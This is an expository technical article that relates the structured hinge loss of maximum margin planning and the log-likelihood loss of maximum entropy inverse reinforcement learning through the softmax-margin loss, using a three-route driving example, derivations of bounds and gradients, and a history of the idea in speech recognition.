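# Softmax-margin and the temperature limits that link hinge loss and log-likelihood in reward learning

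## Two ways to learn a reward from demonstrated paths

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of taking observed behaviour and inferring a reward function that would explain it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward, a number for each step an agent can take, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. According to Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the inverse problem in 1964 as inverse optimal control. Economists later worked on it as structural estimation.

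The problem is easiest to picture in route choice. The analyst has a map of every road segment and permitted turn, and a record of trips that people made on it. The reward is how those people weighed travel time against distance, tolls, hills or awkward junctions, which the record does not show. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers over twelve weeks, on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million routes from Google Maps navigation, on a graph with 200 million states.

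*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) explains why a robot should learn a reward rather than copy an expert's turns. A robot that has only copied a right turn at one intersection has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited. If it has learned that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route there too. Barnes and colleagues add that rewards are attached to road segments, so the same values work for every destination, whereas a table of actions needs new entries for each one.

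A path $y$ is a sequence of states and actions, here a route from a fixed origin to a fixed destination. The demonstrated path $y^*$ is the one the driver took. The features $\varphi(y)$ are measured properties of a path, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, summed over its segments. The path's reward is $w\cdot\varphi(y)$, where $w$ is a vector of reward weights. Trips differ in origin and destination but share the same $w$, and learning the reward means choosing $w$.

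### Why the trips do not settle the reward

Suppose a driver has three routes to work. Route A avoids the toll and keeps to main roads, route B keeps to main roads but has a toll, and route C avoids the toll by using back streets. If the first feature is 1 when a route avoids the toll and the second is 1 when it keeps to main roads, the routes have features (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The driver takes A, and the problem is to find feature weights that explain that choice.

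A differs from B only in the first feature and from C only in the second, so its reward exceeds B's by $w_1$ and C's by $w_2$. Every pair of non-negative weights therefore makes A an optimal route. This includes (100, 0.001) and (0.001, 100), which describe very different drivers. It also includes (0, 0), which gives every route a reward of zero. Since zero weights make every route optimal, they don't explain why a driver chose one route over another.

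The zero reward is the standard example of the difficulty, but not the only one. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that constant rewards are also degenerate solutions, as *Maximum Entropy Semi-Supervised Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts. On a road network, however, a non-zero constant is uninformative only when all paths have the same number of segments, since a constant reward of −1 per segment favours the route with the fewest. Multiplying $w$ by any positive number also leaves the best route unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, which assigns each junction an arbitrary number and adds to each segment's reward the number at its end minus the number at its start. Along any route the intermediate numbers cancel, so all routes between the same two points gain the same total and keep the same ranking.

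Observing more trips does not remove these freedoms. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) sets up reward learning as a linear program and finds that a uniform reward satisfies all of its basic constraints, so a solver may well return it. The paper adds constraints that penalise rewards that make unobserved actions look optimal, and a selection rule that favours rewards under which the demonstrators do much better than a policy assumed to be bad. The choice of reward matters in practice because a reward that reproduces today's trips need not give a credible forecast of what drivers will do after a new toll or a road closure, as Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) point out in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*.

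A learner therefore needs a rule for choosing among rewards that make the observed trips optimal. Maximum margin planning and maximum entropy IRL each provide one.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to spare engineers the tedious work of tuning robot planners by hand. Outdoor robots of the time converted sensor readings into a map of how undesirable each patch of ground was, then planned the least undesirable path across it. Engineers had to tune that conversion, even though a person who can't say how undesirable a patch of grass should be can often draw the path the robot ought to take. In one experiment, the researchers trained the planner on a single example path over satellite imagery. In a part of the map it had not seen, the planner kept to roads if the example had followed a road and sought out trees if the example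 had stayed among them.

Their rule is that the demonstrated path should win clearly, and should win by more against paths that resemble it less. The resemblance enters through a cost function $\Delta(y,y^*)$, a fixed measure of how much path $y$ differs from the demonstrated path, equal to zero when they are the same. For route planning Ratliff and colleagues suggest counting the states on $y$ that the teacher did not visit, and report somewhat better results after smoothing the count so that near misses go almost unpunished. (They call $\Delta$ the loss function and use "cost" for negative reward. Here "cost" always means $\Delta$.) Written as a constraint, the requirement for every alternative path $y$ is

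$$w\cdot\varphi(y^*)\ \ge\ w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y^*).$$

The zero reward fails this requirement because it gives the demonstrated path no lead over any other path. Large weights can meet the requirement too easily, because doubling $w$ doubles every lead. The method therefore looks for the smallest weights that meet it, measured by $\|w\|^2$.

Real demonstrations may satisfy the constraints for no $w$ at all. A driver who takes different routes between the same two points on different days is enough to cause this. Ratliff and colleagues accordingly give each demonstration $i$ a slack variable $\zeta_i$, an amount by which it may fall short, and charge for it:

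$$\min_{w,\zeta}\ \tfrac12\|w\|^2+\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\zeta_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\varphi(y_i^*)+\zeta_i\ \ge\ \max_{y}\big[w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y_i^*)\big]\ \text{ for all } i.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $\gamma$ controls how heavily slack is penalized. A road network has an enormous number of paths, so the maximum on the right replaces a separate inequality for each one. If the demonstrated path satisfies the hardest inequality, it satisfies them all. The original program also weights each demonstration and can penalize either $\zeta_i$ or its square. Ratliff and colleagues used the square in their experiments, but penalizing $\zeta_i$ itself leads to the usual hinge loss.

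The step from the program to that loss is short. Slack is expensive, so at the solution each $\zeta_i$ is exactly as large as its constraint demands and no larger. The constraint then holds with equality, and

$$\zeta_i=\max_{y}\big[w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y_i^*)\big]-w\cdot\varphi(y_i^*).$$

This is never negative, since the demonstrated path is itself among the candidates in the maximum and has cost zero. Substituting it into the objective removes both the constraints and the slack variables. After division by $\gamma$, with $\lambda=1/\gamma$, what remains is

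$$\min_w\ \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{y}\big[w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y_i^*)\big]-w\cdot\varphi(y_i^*)\Big).$$

The term in large brackets is the structured hinge loss, which is the highest cost-augmented reward of any path minus the reward of the demonstrated path. The regularisation strength $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty on large reward weights. The whole objective is convex in $w$, so every local minimum is also a global one. It has kinks, where the gradient is undefined, at points where the maximising path changes. Ratliff and colleagues handle these with the subgradient method, which extends gradient descent to such functions.

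Suppose the cost of each of the three routes is the number of its segments that the driver did not use, which is 1 for B and 3 for C. With the weights $w=(0.5,\,2)$, A is already the best route.

| Route | Features | Reward | Cost | Reward plus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (demonstrated) | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 1 | 3.0 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

B scores 0.5 below A, and C scores 2 below it. The required margins are 1 for B and 3 for C, so A falls short by 0.5 and 1. The hinge loss counts only the larger shortfall, which is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. This loss comes entirely from C, which has by far the lowest reward but also the largest margin, because it differs most from the driver's route. Removing B or raising its reward slightly would not change the loss.

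Ratliff and colleagues distinguished their method from IRL in their 2006 paper, although textbooks now list it under IRL. They wanted to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour and were, in their word, "agnostic" about whether any real reward lay behind it.

### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues, including J. Andrew Bagnell, who also co-wrote *Maximum Margin Planning*, took a probabilistic approach. Their taxi drivers were neither perfect nor consistent, and the researchers thought the margin method had serious drawbacks when no single reward makes the observed behaviour clearly better than every alternative. They also had in mind uses that require more than a single best route. A navigation system that warns of trouble ahead needs the probability that the driver will take a given street, which maximum margin planning does not provide.

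They started from feature matching, a condition Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proposed in 2004, which requires the model's expected features to equal the average features of the demonstrations. If taxi drivers cover an average of four miles of motorway per trip, the model should too. Because reward is linear in the features, a model that matches them has the same expected reward as the drivers, whatever the drivers' true weights are.

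Feature matching has an ambiguity of its own, though, since many different probability distributions over paths have the same average features. Ziebart and colleagues chose among them by the principle of maximum entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, and the distribution with the most of it, among those that match the features, builds in no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. On a network where actions have certain outcomes, that distribution has the form

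$$P(y\mid w)=\frac{\exp(w\cdot\varphi(y))}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{y}\exp(w\cdot\varphi(y)).$$

Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by $e$, about 2.7, relative to the others. Dividing by the sum $Z(w)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Gammelli and colleagues describe the method as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but their equations, like the original ones, define a distribution over paths with a single vector $w$.

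To find $w$, one maximises the likelihood, that is, the probability that the model assigns to the trips people actually made. This is equivalent to the entropy problem with matched features. For a single demonstration, taking the negative logarithm gives the log-likelihood loss,

$$-\log P(y^*\mid w)=\log Z(w)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

This loss is also convex in $w$. Its gradient is the model's expected features minus the demonstrated ones, so the average gradient over all demonstrations is zero exactly when the two match on average. The original formula implicitly uses a temperature of $T=1$, where $T$ is a positive number that divides every reward before exponentiation. The lower the temperature, the more the probability concentrates on the best paths.

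At $w=(0.5,\,2)$ the three routes have exponentiated rewards in the proportion $1 : e^{-0.5} : e^{-2}$, or 1 : 0.607 : 0.135. These sum to 1.742, so route A has probability 1/1.742 = 0.574, B has 0.348, and C has 0.078. The log-likelihood loss is $\log 1.742 = 0.555$.

With these weights, the hinge loss comes entirely from C, while the likelihood loss comes mostly from B. B's reward is close to A's, so B has more than a third of the probability. The likelihood loss does not use the cost, so the figure would still be 0.555 if C were a detour of thirty segments instead of three, with the same features.

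Both methods reduce the ambiguity by penalising the zero reward. With zero weights, the hinge loss equals the largest cost of any path. Under the likelihood, zero weights make all paths equally probable, which fits poorly when drivers favour some routes over others. Both methods also give the overall size of $w$ a meaning, which it lacks when we require only that the demonstrated paths be optimal. Neither can detect a change, such as potential-based shaping, that adds the same amount to the reward of every path between the same endpoints, because both losses depend only on differences in reward between those paths.

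### The same pair in structured prediction

Neither formula requires the options to be paths. Barnes and colleagues observe that learning from routes reduces to a classification problem in which every valid route from origin to destination is a class and the demonstrated route is the correct label. The problem is unusual because there are far too many classes to list, and infinitely many if routes may contain loops.

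Problems of this kind had their own literature, called structured prediction, in which the output has many interdependent parts. One example is assigning a grammatical tree to a sentence, where the number of possible trees grows exponentially with the sentence's length. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (Sutton and McCallum, 2010) describes structured prediction as a combination of classification and graphical modelling, a compact way to represent many variables that depend on one another.

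Structured prediction had already produced both losses. *Conditional Random Fields* (Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira, 2001) introduced a model for labelling sequences, such as the words of a sentence, in which the probability of a whole labelling is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Fitting it by maximum likelihood gives the log-likelihood loss, with labellings in place of paths. Ziebart and colleagues describe their model as an extension of chain-shaped conditional random fields to planning. The margin-based counterpart is the structured support vector machine, whose standard reference is *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables* (Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues, 2005). It extends the ordinary support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a gap as possible, to outputs such as trees and sequences.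 When the margin grows with how bad the wrong output is, its loss is the structured hinge loss. Ratliff and colleagues applied this large-margin framework to planning and used fast planners to solve it.

The likelihood also has origins in transport economics, where recursive logit models describe a driver who chooses one road segment after another, with random variation in taste at each choice. Tran and colleagues show that when the outcome of each move is certain and every trip reaches its destination, the probabilities of these choices multiply to give the same exponential distribution over whole routes.

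So the two approaches appear wherever people learn from structured choices, and textbooks and surveys generally present them as alternatives. Barnes and colleagues group IRL methods by their loss, placing maximum margin planning under margin loss and maximum entropy IRL under cross-entropy, another name for the log-likelihood loss. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which applies IRL to aligning language models, also introduces the two in turn as distinct approaches.

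Side by side, the formulas look less distinct than that:

$$\max_{y}\big[w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y^*)\big]-w\cdot\varphi(y^*)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log\sum_{y}\exp\big(w\cdot\varphi(y)\big)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

Both losses subtract the reward of the demonstrated path from a single number that summarises the rewards of all paths. The hinge loss uses the maximum of reward plus cost. The likelihood uses the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of the rewards, which behaves like a softened maximum, and leaves out the cost. The softmax-margin loss adds the cost inside the softened maximum, and lowering the temperature toward zero turns the softened maximum into a hard one. This raises the question of whether the margin and the likelihood are two objectives or two settings of one.

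## The softmax-margin loss and the family it belongs to

One formula covers both the hinge loss and the log-likelihood loss if it has an adjustable number for each of the two differences between them, a temperature $T$ for the softness of the maximum and a cost weight $c$ for the amount of cost:

$$L_{T,c}(w)=T\log\sum_{y}\exp\!\Big(\frac{w\cdot\varphi(y)+c\,\Delta(y,y^*)}{T}\Big)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

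The first term is the cost-augmented log-partition function, whose sum runs over all paths, including the demonstrated one. At $T=0$ the formula is defined as the limit $T \to 0$, where an ordinary maximum replaces the soft one. Martins, Gimpel and colleagues presented this two-parameter family in *Learning Structured Classifiers with Dual Coordinate Ascent* (2010), for programs that label and parse sentences.

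For any positive temperature, the exponentials also define probabilities,

$$q(y)=\frac{\exp\big([w\cdot\varphi(y)+c\,\Delta(y,y^*)]/T\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big([w\cdot\varphi(y')+c\,\Delta(y',y^*)]/T\big)}.$$

This is the cost-augmented distribution. Because the demonstrated path has cost zero, $-T\log q(y^*)$ equals $L_{T,c}(w)$. Every loss in the family with $T>0$ is therefore $T$ times the negative log-probability of the demonstrated path under $q$. The factor of $T$ keeps the loss in units of reward. Without it, the loss would grow without limit as $T$ approached zero whenever some path had a higher cost-augmented reward than the demonstrated one.

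### Four losses in one formula

Setting $T$ and $c$ each to 0 or 1 gives four losses. The table shows their values on the three routes to work, first with the earlier weights and then with zero weights.

| $T$ | $c$ | Loss | At $w=(0.5,\,2)$ | At $w=(0,\,0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Log-likelihood | 0.555 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 1 | Softmax-margin | 1.680 | 3.170 |
| 0 | 1 | Structured hinge | 1 | 3 |
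| 0 | 0 | Perceptron | 0 | 0 |

With $T=1$ and $c=0$, the cost disappears and the first term is $\log Z(w)$, as in maximum entropy IRL. With $c=1$ instead, the result is the loss that Gimpel and Smith (2010) named softmax-margin in *Softmax-Margin CRFs*. For the three routes, subtracting A's reward of 2.5 from each route's reward plus cost gives differences of 0, 0.5 and 1 for A, B and C. Their exponentials are 1, 1.649 and 2.718, which sum to 5.367. The softmax-margin loss is the logarithm of that sum, 1.680. The hinge loss is the largest of the three differences, 1.

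The perceptron loss is the reward of the best path minus the reward of the demonstrated path. Its name comes from the structured perceptron, an algorithm Michael Collins published in 2002 that changes the weights only when the model's best output is wrong. Researchers in inverse optimisation call the same quantity the suboptimality loss. The loss is zero here because A already has the highest reward. It is also zero when all the weights are zero, and it is the only one of the four losses that the zero reward minimises.

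Lowering the temperature of the ordinary likelihood leads to the perceptron loss, not the hinge loss. On the three routes, the likelihood loss is 0.555 at $T=1$ and 0.0007 at $T=0.1$, and it keeps falling towards zero as $T$ decreases. Getting from maximum entropy IRL to maximum margin planning therefore takes two changes, adding the cost and lowering the temperature, in either order.

Hazan and Urtasun (2010), in *A Primal-Dual Message-Passing Algorithm for Approximated Large Scale Structured Prediction*, connect conditional random fields to structured support vector machines by varying only a temperature. They keep the cost inside the exponential at every temperature, so what they call a conditional random field at $T=1$ is the softmax-margin loss. The model of Lafferty and colleagues lies outside this one-parameter family because it has no cost term.

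$T$ and $c$ can take values other than 0 and 1, although many of these settings are equivalent once the weights and the regularisation are rescaled to match.

### How far the soft maximum lies above the hard one

Write $s_y=w\cdot\varphi(y)+c\,\Delta(y,y^*)$ for the cost-augmented reward of path $y$, $M$ for the largest of these values, and $|Y|$ for the number of paths. The sum $\sum_y\exp(s_y/T)$ contains the term $\exp(M/T)$, and none of its $|Y|$ terms is larger. Hence

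$$\exp(M/T)\ \le\ \sum_y\exp(s_y/T)\ \le\ |Y|\exp(M/T).$$

Taking logarithms, multiplying by $T$ and subtracting the demonstrated reward gives

$$L_{0,c}(w)\ \le\ L_{T,c}(w)\ \le\ L_{0,c}(w)+T\log|Y|.$$

With $c=1$, this places the softened loss above the hinge by at most $T\log|Y|$. The excess vanishes as $T$ goes to zero.

The loss also falls steadily on the way down. Its derivative with respect to temperature is

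$$\frac{\partial L_{T,c}}{\partial T}=\log\sum_y\exp(s_y/T)-\frac1T\sum_y q(y)\,s_y=-\sum_y q(y)\log q(y),$$

where the last step uses $\log q(y)=s_y/T-\log\sum_{y'}\exp(s_{y'}/T)$. The right-hand side is the entropy of the cost-augmented distribution. Entropy is never negative, and it is positive whenever there is more than one path, so a lower temperature always means a lower loss. Hazan and Urtasun express the same relation through norms. The exponential of the log-partition function is the norm of order $1/T$ of the vector of exponentiated rewards, and such a norm shrinks towards the vector's largest entry as its order grows.

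For the three routes, the hinge loss is 1, and the softmax-margin loss with $c=1$ falls from 1.680 at $T=1$ to 1.204 at $T=0.5$ and about 1.0007 at $T=0.1$. The upper bound on the excess over the hinge loss is 1.099 at $T=1$ and 0.110 at $T=0.1$. The actual excess at $T=0.1$ is only about 0.0007 because C leads B by 0.5, five times the temperature, so B adds little to the sum. The loss reaches the bound only when all paths tie. If $k$ paths tie for first place, the excess approaches $T\log k$ at low temperature.

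Road networks have many more than three routes. If a trip passes fifty junctions with two ways on at each, there are $2^{50}$ routes, about $10^{15}$, and $\log|Y|$ is 34.7. At $T=1$ the bound allows an excess of up to 34.7 units of reward, and guaranteeing an excess below 0.1 would take a temperature under 0.003. If routes may contain loops, there are infinitely many and the bound gives no guarantee. The actual excess depends on how many routes come within a few multiples of $T$ of the best one.

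The bound holds at every $w$, and that makes it useful for the learned weights as well as for the loss. Let $J_T$ be the whole training objective at temperature $T$, the average loss plus $(\lambda/2)\|w\|^2$, and let $w_T$ be the weights that minimise it. For simplicity, suppose each trip has $|Y|$ possible routes. Then

$$J_0(w_T)\ \le\ J_T(w_T)\ \le\ J_T(w_0)\ \le\ J_0(w_0)+T\log|Y|.$$

At the weights learned with the soft maximum, the hard objective $J_0$ is within $T\log|Y|$ of its minimum. Because of the quadratic penalty, $J_0$ exceeds its minimum by at least $(\lambda/2)\|w-w_0\|^2$ at any weights $w$, so the two sets of weights are at most $\sqrt{2T\log|Y|/\lambda}$ apart. As $T$ goes to zero, the learned reward therefore converges to the maximum-margin reward, provided $\lambda$ is positive and the set of routes is finite.

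### The gradient and its limit

Differentiating the first term of the loss produces a factor $1/T$ from inside the exponential, which cancels the $T$ in front. What remains is

$$\nabla L_{T,c}(w)=\sum_y q(y)\,\varphi(y)-\varphi(y^*).$$

The gradient is the expected features under the cost-augmented distribution $q$ minus the demonstrated features. This form holds for every $T>0$ and every $c$, which affect the gradient only through $q$.

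In the three-route example, A has both features, B lacks the first and C lacks the second, so the gradient is $(-q(B),\,-q(C))$. Gradient descent raises $w_1$, the weight on avoiding the toll, in proportion to B's probability, and $w_2$, the weight on keeping to main roads, in proportion to C's.

| Setting | $q(A)$ | $q(B)$ | $q(C)$ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T=1$, $c=0$ | 0.574 | 0.348 | 0.078 | (−0.348, −0.078) |
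| $T=1$, $c=1$ | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.507 | (−0.307, −0.507) |
| $T=0.1$, $c=1$ | 0.00005 | 0.007 | 0.993 | (−0.007, −0.993) |
| $T=0$, $c=1$ | 0 | 0 | 1 | (0, −1) |

Without the cost, a step of gradient descent raises $w_1$ about four and a half times as much as $w_2$, because B is the more likely rival. Adding the cost at the same temperature moves half the probability to C, so the step now raises $w_2$ more than $w_1$. Lowering the temperature then removes most of B's remaining influence, which in this example only widens the difference that the cost created.

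Convexity follows from differentiating once more. For any direction $v$ in the space of weights, the second derivative of the loss along $v$ is

$$v^{\top}\nabla^2L_{T,c}(w)\,v=\frac1T\,\mathrm{Var}_q\big[v\cdot\varphi(y)\big]\ \ge\ 0,$$

since no variance is negative. Martins and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a line. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a convex function, and its arguments here depend on $w$ through a linear map plus constants. The costs are among those constants, so adding them cannot spoil convexity. The factor $1/T$ also shows where the kinks of the hinge come from. As the temperature falls, the curvature concentrates at weights where several paths nearly tie, and the loss flattens into linear pieces elsewhere.

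At $T=0$ the loss is a maximum of linear functions, which is convex but has no gradient at the kinks. Away from them, a single path $\hat y$ has the highest cost-augmented reward. The ratio $q(y)/q(\hat y)=\exp(-(M-s_y)/T)$ goes to zero for every other path, so the gradient tends to $\varphi(\hat y)-\varphi(y^*)$. To see that this vector is a subgradient, take any other weights $w'$. The maximum at $w'$ is at least the cost-augmented reward of $\hat y$ there, which gives

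$$L_{0,c}(w')\ \ge\ L_{0,c}(w)+(w'-w)\cdot\big(\varphi(\hat y)-\varphi(y^*)\big).$$

This inequality is the definition of a subgradient. The linear function on the right touches the loss at $w$ and never rises above it.

When several paths tie, the inequality holds for each of them and for any weighted average. Hazan, Schwing and colleagues (2018), in *Blending Learning and Inference in Structured Prediction*, cite Danskin's theorem for the full statement, that the subgradients correspond to the probability distributions over the tied paths. With $w=(0.5,\,2.5)$, B and C both have a cost-augmented reward of 3.5, against 3 for A. As $T$ falls, $q$ approaches one half each for B and C, and the gradient tends to $(-0.5,\,-0.5)$. An algorithm that breaks the tie in favour of B at $T=0$ would use $(-1,\,0)$ and raise only $w_1$. That step leaves the hinge loss at 0.5, because the margin for C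 is still short by the same amount. As Hazan and colleagues point out, subgradient steps don't always lower the loss. At a positive temperature, a small enough gradient step does lower it, unless the gradient is already zero.

### A bound on expected cost

Gimpel and Smith show exactly what the softmax-margin loss adds to the likelihood loss. Let $P$ be the ordinary maximum entropy model, without the cost and with $T=1$. Since $\exp(w\cdot\varphi(y))=Z(w)P(y)$, the sum inside the softmax-margin loss is $Z(w)\sum_yP(y)\exp\Delta(y,y^*)$, and taking its logarithm splits the loss in two:

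$$L_{1,1}(w)=\underbrace{\log Z(w)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*)}_{\text{log-likelihood loss}}+\ \log \mathbb{E}_P\big[\exp\Delta(y,y^*)\big].$$

The second term is at least the expected cost. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm is concave. Hence

$$\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp\Delta]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_P[\log\exp\Delta]=\mathbb{E}_P[\Delta].$$

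The log-likelihood loss cannot be negative, so the whole softmax-margin loss is an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}_P[\Delta]$, the average cost of a route drawn at random from the model. Researchers in structured prediction call this average the risk. Minimising the risk directly is usually a non-convex problem, so a convex upper bound is attractive.

For the three routes, the expected cost is $0.348\times1+0.078\times3=0.581$. The second term of the decomposition is 1.125, and adding the likelihood loss of 0.555 gives 1.680 again. The bound is loose even here, and large costs make it much looser. If C were a detour of thirty segments with the same features, the expected cost would be about 2.7, but the softmax-margin loss would be about 28. Because the cost is exponentiated, one improbable but very different route can dominate the loss. Lowering such a loose upper bound need not lower the expected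 cost, so the inequality alone is weak evidence that the loss serves its purpose.

The hinge loss bounds the cost of the route with the highest ordinary reward, now called $\hat y$, rather than the cost of a random route. The hinge's maximum is at least $w\cdot\varphi(\hat y)+\Delta(\hat y,y^*)$, and $w\cdot\varphi(\hat y)$ is at least $w\cdot\varphi(y^*)$, so the hinge loss is at least $\Delta(\hat y,y^*)$. Softening the maximum only raises the loss, so this bound holds at every temperature when $c=1$, as Hazan and colleagues note.

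Another route to the bound on expected cost comes from speech recognition. McDermott, Watanabe and Nakamura (2009), in *Margin-Space Integration of MPE Loss via Differencing of MMI Functionals*, differentiated the loss with respect to the cost weight. In the notation used here, their result is

$$\frac{\partial L_{T,c}}{\partial c}=\sum_y q(y)\,\Delta(y,y^*),$$

the expected cost under the cost-augmented distribution. At $c=0$ this is the ordinary expected cost under the model. Integrating from 0 to 1 recovers the second term of Gimpel and Smith's decomposition as an average of expected costs over all cost weights in between. In the example, the expected cost rises from 0.581 at $c=0$ to 1.827 at $c=1$, and its average over that range is 1.125. A larger $c$ moves probability towards costly routes, so the average can't be lower than the starting value, and Jensen's inequality follows.

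Gimpel and Smith also tried minimising $\log\mathbb{E}_P[\exp\Delta]$ by itself, which they call the Jensen risk bound. Its gradient takes less computation than that of the risk, but the function is the difference of two convex functions and is not convex in general. Training from all-zero weights failed, so they started from weights already fitted by likelihood.

### Why prediction leaves the cost out

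The cost measures a route's distance from the demonstrated route, and a navigation system has no demonstrated route when it predicts the route of a new trip. The distribution $q$ is therefore available only in training, and prediction uses the learned weights with $c=0$.

In training, the cost gives every wrong route a head start that grows with how wrong the route is, and the weights must overcome it. McDermott and colleagues explain their speech version similarly, saying that making it harder for good transcripts to beat bad ones in training may help them win more often in use. If the demonstrated route wins despite the head start its rivals get, removing that head start leaves it ahead of each rival by at least $c\,\Delta(y,y^*)$, the margin of maximum margin planning. This lead gives some protection when a new trip differs slightly from those in the training data.

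Gimpel and Smith implement the handicap as extra features with fixed weights, used only when computing the partition function in training. The demonstrated output has cost zero, so these features never affect its score. For routes, a feature could add $c$ to a route's score for each of its road segments that the driver did not use. The method requires a cost that splits into local parts the way the other features do, as a count of these segments does.

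Dropping the cost for prediction means that a softmax-margin model of the taxi drivers would no longer guarantee feature matching in its predicted probabilities. At a minimum of the unregularised loss, the average gradient is zero, so the demonstrated features match the expected features under the cost-augmented distributions. Prediction uses the distributions without the cost, and their expected features generally differ.

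### Origins in speech recognition

The combination of margin and soft maximum first appeared as a way to cope with too many constraints. In 2006 Sha and Saul, in *Large Margin Hidden Markov Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, were training a model that assigns a speech sound to each short slice of a recording. They wanted the correct sequence of labels to outscore every other by at least the number of labels that differ. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the length of the recording, so they replaced the maximum over wrong sequences with a soft maximum, which dynamic programming can compute efficiently. In the notation for paths, their loss is

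$$\max\{0,u\},\qquad u=\log\sum_{y\ne y^*}\exp\big(w\cdot\varphi(y)+\Delta(y,y^*)\big)-w\cdot\varphi(y^*).$$

The sum leaves out the correct sequence, and an outer hinge remains, so the loss can be exactly zero. Including the correct sequence in the sum turns the loss into $\log(1+e^u)$, the softmax-margin loss. For the three routes, $u$ is 1.474 and $\log(1+e^u)$ is 1.680.

Povey, Kanevsky and colleagues (2008), in *Boosted MMI for model and feature-space discriminative training*, reached nearly the same objective by starting from likelihood. MMI stands for maximum mutual information, the speech field's name for maximising the probability of the correct transcript given the audio. They boosted the likelihood of competing transcripts in proportion to their errors. Saon and Povey (2008), in *Penalty Function Maximization for Large Margin HMM Training*, then explained the connection to Sha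 and Saul. They included the correct sequence in the sum and observed that this makes the outer hinge unnecessary, because the logarithm of the full sum always exceeds the correct sequence's score.

Saon and Povey also had to choose $c$. The derivative of the loss in $c$ is an expected cost, which is never negative, so minimising the loss over $c$ would drive $c$ to zero. They added a term that lowers the loss as $c$ grows, with a constant that sets the balance. At the resulting optimum, the expected share of wrongly labelled frames under the cost-augmented distribution equals that constant, which they set to one half. The temperature poses a similar problem, because the loss falls whenever $T$ does. Researchers cannot choose either number from training loss alone, and often tune them on held-out data.

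In *Modified MMI/MPE*, Heigold, Deselaers and colleagues (2008) proved that the likelihood criterion with a margin term converges to the hinge loss at every value of the weights as the temperature goes to zero. They credit a 2003 paper by Zhang and others with a similar approximation for ordinary multiclass support vector machines. McDermott and colleagues had both parameters in one formula by 2009, a year before Martins and colleagues, though for speech models that are not linear in their parameters.

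Several groups brought the idea into general structured prediction in 2010. Gimpel and Smith named the loss and gave its decomposition and the bound on risk. They also co-wrote the paper by Martins and colleagues. Hazan and colleagues credit the temperature version to Pletscher, Ong and Buhmann, and to Hazan and Urtasun. The papers use different notation; for example, $\gamma$ is an inverse temperature in one and a cost weight in another.

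| Source | Temperature $T$ | Cost weight $c$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sha and Saul | 1 | 1 |
| Saon and Povey | 1 | $\rho$ |
| Heigold and colleagues | $1/\gamma$ | 1 |
| McDermott and colleagues | $1/\psi$ | $\sigma$ |
| Gimpel and Smith | 1 | 1, with a tuned multiplier in experiments |
| Hazan and Urtasun | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| Martins and colleagues | $1/\beta$ | $\gamma$ |

A later extension covers data that contain only part of each output, as when a GPS record has gaps and several routes fit it. *Marginal Structured SVM with Hidden Variables* (Ping, Liu and Ihler, 2014) uses one temperature for the outputs and another for the hidden variables. Taking the output temperature to zero while keeping the other at 1 gives a margin method that averages over the hidden possibilities instead of using only the best one. The demonstrated path's score then also becomes a log-sum-exp, and because the loss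 subtracts it, the objective is no longer convex in general.

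## Why temperature matters only relative to cost and regularisation

Training with the softmax-margin loss involves three parameters: the temperature $T$, the cost weight $c$ and the regularisation strength $\lambda$. Martins and colleagues note in a footnote that these have only two degrees of freedom, because changing all three together in the right proportions does not change the learning problem.

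To see this, write the objective as

$$J(w;T,c,\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L^{(i)}_{T,c}(w),$$

where $L^{(i)}_{T,c}$ is the loss on demonstration $i$. Now multiply $w$, $T$ and $c$ by a positive number $a$. Inside the exponential, $a$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels:

$$L_{aT,ac}(aw)=aT\log\sum_y\exp\Big(\frac{a\,w\cdot\varphi(y)+ac\,\Delta(y,y^*)}{aT}\Big)-a\,w\cdot\varphi(y^*)=a\,L_{T,c}(w).$$

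The squared norm in the penalty grows by $a^2$, so dividing $\lambda$ by $a$ makes the penalty grow by $a$ too. Hence

$$J(aw;\,aT,\,ac,\,\lambda/a)=a\,J(w;\,T,c,\lambda).$$

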